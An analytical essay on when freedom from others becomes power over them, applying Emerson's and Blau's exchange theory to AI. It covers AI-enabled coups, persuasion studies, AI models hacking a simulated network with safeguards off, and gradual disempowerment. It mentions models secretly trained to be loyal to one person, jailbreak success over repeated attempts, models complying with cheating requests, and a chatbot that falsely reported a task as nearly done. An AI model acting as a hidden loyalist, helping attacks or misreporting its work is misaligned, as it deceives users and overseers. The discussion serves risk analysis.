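Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of such limits. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its ability to hack into software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. There are good reasons to keep a hacking tool from the public, but a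 security consultant working alone whom Anthropic turns down can't do with AI what an approved competitor can.

This dependence is more one-sided than the one it replaces. The analyst's colleagues could refuse to help her, but they wanted favours in return and had to face her the next morning. The provider loses almost nothing if she leaves, and it can change its prices or rules for all its customers on the same day. In interdependence theory's terms, the provider has a lot of fate control over her and she has practically none over it. She can't do much about broken promises either. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants, a business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed and she had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot afterwards.

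A user's dependence on an AI provider also varies with her alternatives. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, Teddy switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, which solved the problem at once. With several good providers, a user depends very little on any one of them, though switching won't help if they all impose the same limit. She can also go back to working as she did before AI, but this option may get worse with time. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people's creative work declined once they lost access to AI. The programmer who used to help the analyst may also have left the company by then.

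She could stop depending on the provider by running an open-weight model such as Llama 3.3 on her own computer. Nobody could then withdraw it, raise its price or add restrictions. Llama 3.3 cheated less readily than the closed models in the dice experiment, so an open-weight model isn't necessarily more obedient as supplied, but she could try to make it so by rewriting its standing instructions or retraining it.

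Running her own model would give her some impunity as well as independence. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million conversations because those conversations took place on Anthropic's service, and a provider with that access can also look for misuse and close accounts. If she runs a model on her own computer, no one else has a record of her conversations. The police can still seize the computer, and the law still applies to whatever she does with it.

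For most people this freedom is expensive. A large model needs costly chips, a lot of electricity and someone who can keep it working. If she rents a server instead, she depends on the company that owns it. The model she can afford to run may also be weaker than the one she could rent, and it won't improve unless she can train it further or replace it with a better one that somebody publishes.

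## How can freedom from others turn into power over them?

An analyst who learns to work without her colleagues becomes freer, but they still don't have to do what she tells them. The conversion of personal power into social power depends on their situation as well as hers. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a short theoretical paper in sociology, offers a way to work out when it happens. Emerson thought power was a property of relationships. A man may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so saying he "has power" means little until we say over whom.

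### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson starts with dependence. A depends more on B the more A wants something B controls, such as money, company or respect, and less if A can get it elsewhere. A woman who wants to build a house, for example, depends more on her bank the more she wants the house, and less if other banks would lend to her. How hard it is to switch also matters, so a job at the other end of the country does less to free an employee from her boss than a job across the road.

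A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's main claim is that this equals B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = B's dependence on A

A's advantage = B's dependence on A − A's dependence on B

He left open how wanting and alternatives combine, so the numbers here are only illustrations. Suppose a ruler pays and feeds his soldiers, so they need him at a level of 6, while he needs them at a level of 5. His advantage is 1. He can give orders, but if he sends them into a hopeless battle they may desert, and he can't easily manage without them. Then a neighbouring king offers to lend him mercenaries, and his need for his own soldiers falls to 1. His advantage rises to 5, even though their need for him is still 6.

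By Emerson's definition, the ruler's power over his soldiers has stayed at 6, while their power over him has fallen from 5 to 1, which is a gain in personal power for him. Whether he has also gained social power depends on whether we subtract one side's power from the other's. Blau (1964), in *Exchange And Power In Social Life*, does subtract. He counts as power only what remains of a person's ability to withhold rewards and inflict punishments after allowing for what others can do to him. Emerson thought two close friends who need each other equally may have a great deal of power over each other, while Blau would say that neither has any. Blau's definition seems better for studying how personal power turns into social power, because soldiers who could once refuse a bad order and now can't would hardly agree that the ruler's power over them had stayed the same.

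Freedom from others can turn into power over them without anyone intending it. Emerson imagines two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns choosing the game. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. A is now less often available, and B, who misses the company, starts agreeing to whatever A suggests. A gradually notices this and comes to dominate B. Emerson also lists results from two experiments that fit the story. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about belonging to it, and less when other groups accepted them. He gives no figures, and because the results concern a group's power over its members, they don't show that a person who becomes independent starts to dominate others.

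### Why a hermit has no such advantage

Suppose a blacksmith and his village need each other equally. The blacksmith moves into the hills, grows his own food and stops needing the village. While the villagers still need him, he has power over them and could charge an outrageous price for shoeing a horse. When a new blacksmith arrives, they stop needing him too, and he still has a lot of freedom from others but no power over anyone.

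The ruler and the hermit both came to need other people less. The ruler gained an advantage because his soldiers still needed him, but the hermit lost his when the villagers found another blacksmith. Independence therefore gives people power over others only if those others still need them or can be coerced. The hermit could regain power over the villagers if the new blacksmith died, or if he took a rifle and sat above the only road to the market.

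Blau shows that coercion and need, though different, are hard to separate. A man might offer you $100 to do a job, or threaten to take $100 from you if you refuse. Either way, you will be $100 better off doing the job than refusing. Blau at first counts only the threat as power, because refusing in that case would leave you worse off than you were before. But people get used to regular rewards. An employee who expects her wages every month experiences dismissal as a loss, so her employer can use her pay much as he would use a threat. Blau therefore counts withholding a regular reward as power too.

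The ruler could lose his advantage by using his new freedom too fully. According to Blau, someone who can supply what people need has only potential power over them until he supplies it or commits to doing so. Any employer who could offer us a better job has something we want, but only our present employer can take away the salary we are used to. If the ruler dismisses his soldiers, he can no longer threaten to stop their pay. He would then have to rely on their hope of getting their jobs back, or on the mercenaries' weapons.

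An advantage also affects other people only if its holder uses it, and the studies in which autonomy reduced people's desire for power suggest that many wouldn't. Leach and colleagues found only a weak link between feeling free and feeling influential, as we would expect if most free people are more like hermits than rulers.

### How the weaker side can respond

Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then tries to reduce it. He identified four ways to do so, which the table applies to the soldiers after the mercenaries have arrived.

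| Response | Effect | What the soldiers might do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | they want less from the ruler | stop caring about pay and promotion | they need his pay to eat |
| Alternatives | they can get what they want elsewhere | join another army or find farm work | nobody else is hiring, or he won't let them leave |
| Coalition | the ruler loses his alternatives | agree with the mercenaries that neither group will fight without the other | they can't organise, or he can do without both groups |
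| Status | the ruler wants more from them | give him honours that he comes to value | he doesn't care what they think of him |

Withdrawal ends a person's dependence, whereas getting used to being dominated leaves it in place. Emerson's example is a young woman with a strict upbringing who badly wants to go on dates, and a man who takes her out occasionally while seeing other women. When he presses her for sex, she might relax her moral views so that agreeing troubles her less, but she would still be exposed to his next demand. If she instead loses interest in dating and concentrates on a career, he loses his power over her. Blau adds that religious and political ideals can help people do without material goods, although believers may then come to depend on the movement that supplies the ideals. Withdrawal is of little use to someone who needs medicine or faces violence, because people can't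 simply decide to stop caring about their health or safety.

Finding alternatives works better. Blau measures dependence by the gap between what people get now and the best they could get elsewhere. If a firm pays its clerks £32,000 and the best they could earn elsewhere is £27,000, the gap is £5,000. If the firm uses its power over them to cut their pay by £4,000, the gap shrinks to £1,000, and the clerks have much less reason to put up with anything else. An employer can therefore use up this power by exercising it. But he can go much further if he is the only employer in town, because the clerks' next best option may be unemployment.

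Emerson thought that ordinary authority depends on coalitions, just as strikes and revolts do. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean told him to polish her car, his colleagues would take his side. The two experiments that Emerson lists found that weaker people formed coalitions to control stronger ones, and that the member who depended least on a coalition got the largest share of its rewards. People who join forces against a powerful person may thus create a new, smaller inequality among themselves.

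The political scientist Keith Dowding argues that some groups can fail to organise even if nobody is trying to stop them, because groups differ in how easily they can mobilise. He warns against assuming that somebody powerful must be to blame whenever people are powerless. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that the powerful often help to create the difficulty, sometimes without meaning to. In the United States, they note, companies faced only mild penalties for breaking the laws that protect workers who try to form a union, and could usually outlast the workers in a dispute. In the American South, racism kept striking white workers from joining forces with black workers against mining companies. Dowding's warning is reasonable, but these examples suggest that a person who gains an advantage may also gain ways to keep others from combining against her.

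Giving the stronger person status can make him need the people who admire him. In an example with invented numbers, Emerson describes a group whose need for its most valued member is 5, while his need for the group is only 1 because other groups would welcome him. The members give him prestige, which they can easily do, until his need for them is also 5. Blau notes that people who want to keep power have reason to avoid such dependence, and mentions a gang leader who didn't like to borrow money from his richer followers.

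Coalitions and offers of status have no effect on someone who is completely independent, since both work by making the stronger side need the weaker side more. If the ruler no longer needed his soldiers, a strike would deprive him of nothing, and he might not care for their admiration either. The soldiers could still try to want less or find other work. They might also turn their weapons on him, a response that Emerson's four don't cover well and that Blau adds. On Blau's account, a powerful person must therefore not need what others offer, and must also keep them from getting what they need elsewhere or taking it by force. They must also go on wanting it, and the hermit meets only the first of these requirements.

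### Is power over others a kind of ability?

Philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether "power over" people is a form of "power to" do things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some treat it as one ability among others, the ability to impose one's will on people. Peter Morriss also defines power as an ability and focuses on "power to". On this view, the ruler has gained two abilities rather than converted one thing into another. He can now refuse his soldiers' demands and, because they still need him, impose more of his own. Whether a new capability brings power over others therefore depends on what its holder can now make happen.

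Other theorists, such as Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg, think that "power to" and "power over" mean fundamentally different things. If they are right, we can't infer anything about someone's power over others from the fact that she can do more, unless we find something that connects the two. The disagreement may make little practical difference here, because either way we would have to check whether other people need her or have reason to fear her.

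Dowding's definitions give a more exact test. Lukes and Haglund quote his distinction between "outcome power", the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, and "social power", the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. By these definitions, conversion occurs when greater outcome power lets someone change others' incentives. The ruler meets this test because he can now threaten to replace any soldier who disobeys. The hermit does not, because his ability to chop more wood than before gives nobody a new reason to obey him.

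The word "deliberately" makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose the ruler threatens nobody, but the soldiers see the mercenaries arrive and stop complaining about the food. Dowding calls getting what you want without trying "luck", and says that people whose position regularly brings them what they want are "systematically lucky". He gives the example of capitalists, whose interests politicians may protect without being asked. Lukes and Haglund object that business owners constrain politicians by making ordinary business decisions, and that such a regular pattern can't plausibly be a matter of luck alone. But Dowding says that people who are powerful as well as lucky can respond when someone challenges their interests. The ruler could do so, and Dowding can therefore agree that the ruler has gained power even if he never uses it. The disagreement matters more for people who get their way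 but couldn't respond to a challenge.

Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that both expressions refer to social relations and describe two aspects of a single concept of social power. In a sentence quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, she writes that they "refer to the same social facts". If so, a capability is social from the beginning, and turning it into power over others changes relationships that already existed. Even the hermit can build a hut only because other people let him have the land. Independence does often rely on other people's restraint, but that seems to be a fact about how people live, not about what "power" means, since the last person alive could still build a hut. And if we call both the hermit's freedom and the ruler's advantage social power, we still need a way to tell them apart.

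According to Kolodny's *Partners and Patients* (2023), Arash Abizadeh defines social power as the capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some people, despite the resistance of others. Kolodny objects that this definition makes all of an agent's power social. In place of the people who resist, Kolodny's definition refers to the people whom the outcome affects, whether or not they resist.

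Both definitions fit this conversion well because they distinguish the people whose help someone needs from the people that person affects. Suppose the ruler taxes 100,000 people and needs 1,000 soldiers to do it. If he later needs only 50, he can still tax as many people, but far fewer could stop him by refusing to help. He can now overcome the taxpayers' resistance with less assistance, as in Abizadeh's definition, and affect the same people with fewer partners, as in Kolodny's. The hermit needs no help to cook his dinner, but this gives him no power over others because his dinner doesn't affect them.

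Kolodny's definition also covers people who don't resist because they don't know what is happening. If the hermit lived upstream of the village, he could poison its water even if the villagers didn't need him or obey him. That would be social power, although it doesn't fit easily into Emerson's account, in which A makes a demand and B gives in. But in most such cases the person could also make a threat. The hermit, for example, could demand a sheep in return for not poisoning the water.

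### When everybody gains the same capability

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason why a very useful new capability might bring no power over others. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he reasoned that one man's power hinders the effects of another's, so what matters is how far one exceeds the other. Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If two neighbours in a dispute over a fence hire equally good lawyers, neither gains an advantage over the other.

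Field (2014) argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early and late works. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a person's power as his "present means" to obtain some future good, which doesn't mention anyone else. The idea that power is comparative fits situations in which people get in each other's way. Farmers can all eat better if they each get a better plough, but a better sword gives a farmer no edge in a fight if every other farmer gets one too.

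In Emerson's terms, the ruler's need for his soldiers fell from 5 to 1 when the mercenaries arrived. Suppose another lord now offers the soldiers land, and their need for the ruler falls from 6 to 2. Both sides are then freer than they were at the start, but the ruler's advantage is 1 again. If Hobbes's early view is right, personal power becomes power over others only when some people gain more of it than the people they deal with.

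But giving everyone the same capability doesn't guarantee that they gain equally. Suppose anyone can buy a cheap machine that lets one person weave as much cloth as ten. A mill owner who buys one needs fewer weavers. A weaver who buys one can make more cloth, but she still needs the mill owner's wages unless she can find her own customers. If she can't, the machine has reduced his dependence on her without reducing hers on him. So whether a capability gives anyone an edge depends on how it changes each side's need for the other, as well as on who has it.

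Hobbes came close to Emerson's idea in a passage of *Leviathan* reprinted in *Module 5*, a course text on power. He wrote that a man's worth is what others would give for the use of his power, so it depends on "the need and judgement of another". An able commander is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peacetime, even if he is just as skilled. He could be fully independent and still lose his influence when the war ended. Blau points out that powerful people have an interest in preserving the values that make others need them, and a commander who wanted to stay important might have a similar reason to prolong the war.

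## Is AI capability likely to turn into power over others?

AI probably won't give most users much power over others. The analyst's colleagues, for example, can subscribe to the same chatbot. People are more likely to gain such power if they can use a stronger system than everyone else, and whoever controls the system is the most likely to gain it. Ordinary users are also more likely to gain it if they already have power over others. An employer, for instance, may come to need his staff less while they need him as much as before.

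An ordinary user gets the same version of a model as anyone else who pays for it. Someone with privileged access can use a model that the public can't, or a public model with fewer restrictions. The privileged user might be an approved security firm, an intelligence agency or a researcher at the company that built the model. Whoever controls the model decides what it will do and who may use it. That is normally the company's leadership, but it could be a government that takes over the company or an engineer who secretly alters the model.

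By Emerson's reasoning, becoming more independent gives people power over others only if those others still need them or can be coerced. AI could meet this condition by replacing the people whose refusal to cooperate restrains the powerful, by giving the people who have it a direct way to influence or harm others, or by changing how much people need one another.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

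*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to carry them out and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems could do most of this work, the general would need far fewer people.

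Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI capability could turn into power over others. A leader might fill the army or civil service with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and it would work normally in government offices until he needed it. Or a small group might keep the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons to itself. The paper is mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and about future systems that outperform human experts in these fields.

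A plot that needs fewer helpers is less likely to be exposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each helper independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 helpers, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With 50 helpers, it is about 60 per cent, and the general can pick the 50 he trusts most. Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and one refusal can set off many. But a smaller group still has fewer people who might refuse first.

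The best experimental evidence is indirect. In the studies by Köbis and colleagues, AI models carried out requests to cheat far more often than people did, but misreporting die rolls is very different from helping to arrest a parliament. Developers can also train models to refuse. A general with an ordinary account would then face refusals from the company's model instead of from his soldiers, but whoever controls the model could retrain it to comply.

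The strongest objection is that a coup takes physical force. AI systems can plan and write orders, but somebody has to hold the airport and the television station, and armies still consist almost entirely of people. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would depend on the engineers and power stations that kept them running. He would also have to trust the machines, because if they seized power for him and didn't hand it over, he would have no soldiers to send against them. That risk might deter a careful plotter but wouldn't protect the public from a reckless one.

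The objection seems decisive against a coup carried out mostly by today's AI systems. It is weaker against the general argument, because a ruler can gain a lot of power by replacing only some of his helpers. A government that wanted to read all its citizens' messages would once have needed thousands of clerks, some of whom would have objected or talked to a journalist. With AI it might need only a few dozen technicians.

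This route works mainly for people who already have authority over a large group and are restrained by their helpers. When the founder replaces ten employees with AI agents, he gains no power over them, because they just work somewhere else. But a minister who replaces a thousand clerks still has power over millions of citizens. Privileged access to systems that his opponents lacked would help the minister, but the company could still cut him off. The person who controls the model may not need a public position, because a model secretly loyal to him could give him influence inside every organisation that uses it.

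### Persuading people

AI can also give someone power over people who don't work for him or need him. Persuasion is the best-studied example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that was trying to change their mind. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

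The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat. The AI figure is the average for the first two studies.

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
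| AI | 13.9 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them.

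AI also changed what people did. In another of the team's experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. Most of this increase came from people who already supported the cause. The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so a campaign can't assume that a chatbot that changes people's opinions will also get them to act.

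Most of the effect on opinions fades. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. More of the effect on opinions may remain after a shorter time, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Even 1.9 points could decide a close election, but only if a large share of voters had talked to the chatbot.

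Getting voters to talk to a chatbot is the main difficulty. Participants in these experiments were paid to do it, and most voters would rather do something else. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were exposed to them. Allowing for the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. A campaign would save $260,000 to $520,000 persuading 10,000 people this way, if enough people were willing to chat. But the researchers thought ordinary methods were much easier to scale up. Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones they tested, but campaigns would still have to get voters to talk to them.

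An ordinary user can argue with her neighbours through a chatbot, but few of them will stay for a 14-minute conversation, and those who disagree can use a chatbot to answer her. A large campaign with privileged access to a better model also has to find an audience, but it has more money to do so and an advantage in each conversation.

The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. It can also influence its users again after the effect of one conversation has worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to its model, since it decides which positions the model will argue for. Two campaigns that use equally persuasive AI may cancel each other out, as Hobbes thought equal powers do, but neither can easily counter a bias in the model they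 both use.

A company that did this would risk losing users once they noticed. Users could easily spot a refusal to criticise one party, but they would find it harder to notice a model that argued both sides and supplied better evidence for one of them. None of these experiments tested whether people can detect this kind of bias when it is spread over months of ordinary use.

By making persuasion cheaper, AI could also help people with little power. A tenants' group that can't afford canvassers might use AI to argue its case against a property company that can afford them. Whether this reduces or increases inequality depends on the group getting a model as good as the company's, and on people reading its messages.

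### Breaking into networks

Someone who can get into an organisation's computer network can threaten to stop its work or publish its secrets. This gives her power over the organisation even if it needs nothing from her.

The best evidence on what AI can do here is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body, had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network that contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model use to get in, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded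 with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The result is also relevant to Davidson and his co-authors' argument. Anyone who wanted to attack a well-protected network used to need several specialists, any of whom could have refused. With an AI system that does the work alone, the attacker no longer has to pay specialists or get them to agree.

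The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute also ran the test with the models' security safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do for the company that controls them, or for anyone it exempts from the safeguards. Ordinary subscribers get a version that refuses most requests to carry out such attacks.

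However, criminals can use other models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. But it said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI had made the attacks faster and cheaper, which still increases an attacker's power if he can now threaten a hundred companies in the time he used to spend on ten.

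Breaking into a network arguably gives an attacker only brief and narrow power. The victim can disconnect the affected machines, restore its files from backups and repair the weakness, and then the attacker has to start again. An employer's power over a clerk, by contrast, lasts as long as she needs her wages. An ordinary criminal is therefore unlikely to end up controlling the companies he attacks. But a government, or anyone else with a better AI system than the defenders have, could attack many organisations at once and find a new way in whenever the defenders fixed the last weakness, so its power might last longer.

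### When other people lose their bargaining weight

Someone with a capability can also gain power without doing anything to anyone, if other people come to need him more or he comes to need them less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't function without people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

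AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax soon runs out of money if its citizens are too ill or too angry to work. If it instead gets most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies, it can neglect its citizens without losing much revenue, while they still need its hospitals and police as much as before. In Emerson's terms, the government's advantage over them has grown, even though its officials may never have wanted more power.

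Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to help turn AI capability into power over others. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, so even managers who dislike handing decisions to AI may do it. The companies that gain can then spend some of their money lobbying against rules that would protect workers. People might remain comfortable but have less and less say, or they might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

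The argument is a forecast, and the figures in the paper don't show that the process has begun. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, even as tractors and computers spread. A sceptic could take this as evidence that machines don't reduce workers' share. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may be able to do those other tasks too. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it doesn't establish whether the share will fall, or how quickly.

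The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although workers and voters have often organised against changes that threatened them. He argues that how people interpret AI will matter as well as what it does. If they expect it to make them powerless, they may revolt long before it could do so. He thinks the future could therefore branch or reverse rather than follow a smooth trend.

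This is a fair criticism of the scenario's confidence, though Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. Neither paper shows which side would win. If an insurer replaces half its clerks, the clerks may vote for a tax on automated work while the company pays lobbyists to oppose it. Each side has sometimes won past disputes of this kind.

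When people resist probably matters a great deal, because a strike would no longer hurt an employer once AI could do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people organise early. But early conflict might not help them if it gave a frightened government a reason to use AI for surveillance.

An ordinary user who employs people can gain power in this way. The insurer can reduce its need for clerks with a model that anyone can use, and giving each clerk the same chatbot may not restore the balance, just as a cheap loom does not restore it for the mill owner's weavers. With privileged access, the insurer could also take business from its competitors, which would leave the clerks with fewer employers to choose from. The company that controls the model would gain power over both the clerks and the insurer if they could no longer manage without the model and had no good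 rival to switch to. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which companies and governments leave so many decisions to AI systems that no person is really in charge. People would then lose power without anyone else gaining it.

### What could stop it

Several things make it harder to turn AI capability into power over others. The table lists the main drawback of each one and gives a rough judgement of how much it limits each kind of holder.

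| Obstacle | Ordinary user | Privileged access | Control of the system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access to AI | strong | moderate | weak | more people can do harm |
| Open-weight models | mixed | moderate | moderate | nobody can withdraw them |
| Defensive uses | moderate | moderate | weak | expense and disruption |
| Providers' restrictions | strong | moderate | none | more power for providers |
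| Courts and law | strong | strong | moderate | slow and uneven enforcement |

More than a billion people used AI in 2026, which makes it hard for any one of them to gain much power over the rest. If a landlord uses a chatbot to write a threatening letter, his tenant can use one to find out that the threat has no legal basis. But wide access doesn't limit the power of the company that supplies them both, and it may increase the number of people who depend on that company.

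Wide access also helps people who want to cause harm. If one user in a million wanted to cause serious harm and could get the system to help, a billion users would include a thousand such people. The tenant's chatbot protects her because the landlord's letter works only if she believes it. But when someone attacks a hospital's network, having the same model as the attacker protects the hospital only if it has already used the model to find and repair its weak points. Making AI widely available therefore does more to equalise persuasion and bargaining than to prevent attacks.

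Open-weight models limit the power of the companies that control the leading systems. A company that doubled its prices or biased its answers would lose customers if a free model were nearly as good. But attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, and a developer who regrets publishing one can't get the copies back. If open models stay some months behind the best closed ones, they protect people better from a company that slowly exploits its customers than from someone who suddenly uses the strongest system against them.

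Defenders can use AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI lets people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. The developers of Linux, which most servers run on, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in its kernel, or core, in a single month. The NCSC head still expected attacks to rise. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), his colleague Dave Chismon gives as a reason that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker may not care if his AI agent crashes a machine, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the system that holds its patients' records.

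People may also be able to defend themselves against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a little teaching about AI gave people some protection. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems to do less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels didn't make the messages less persuasive.

Providers' restrictions work mainly against ordinary users. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers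 risky, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

These restrictions don't bind the company that sets them. The company also decides who gets the unrestricted version, which gives it power over everyone who wants access. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend limits on the company as well. It would train its models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities among several groups so that none had them to itself. Sharing carries the same risk as wide access, though on a smaller scale, because each additional group might misuse the capabilities or let somebody steal them.

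Courts can punish an ordinary user who hacks or defrauds people, and a security firm that misuses privileged access. They can also fine an AI company or order it to change what it does. Law works less well when the offender is the government that runs the courts, when the attacker lives in a country that won't extradite them, or when the victims don't know what has happened, as with a subtle bias in a chatbot.

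A judge depends on police officers, bank clerks and civil servants to carry out her orders, including orders against a minister. If AI systems that obeyed the minister did those jobs, he could ignore the judge without persuading anyone to disobey her. A country that wanted its courts to restrain whoever controls AI would therefore have to keep people in some of those jobs, or make sure the systems replacing them obeyed the courts.
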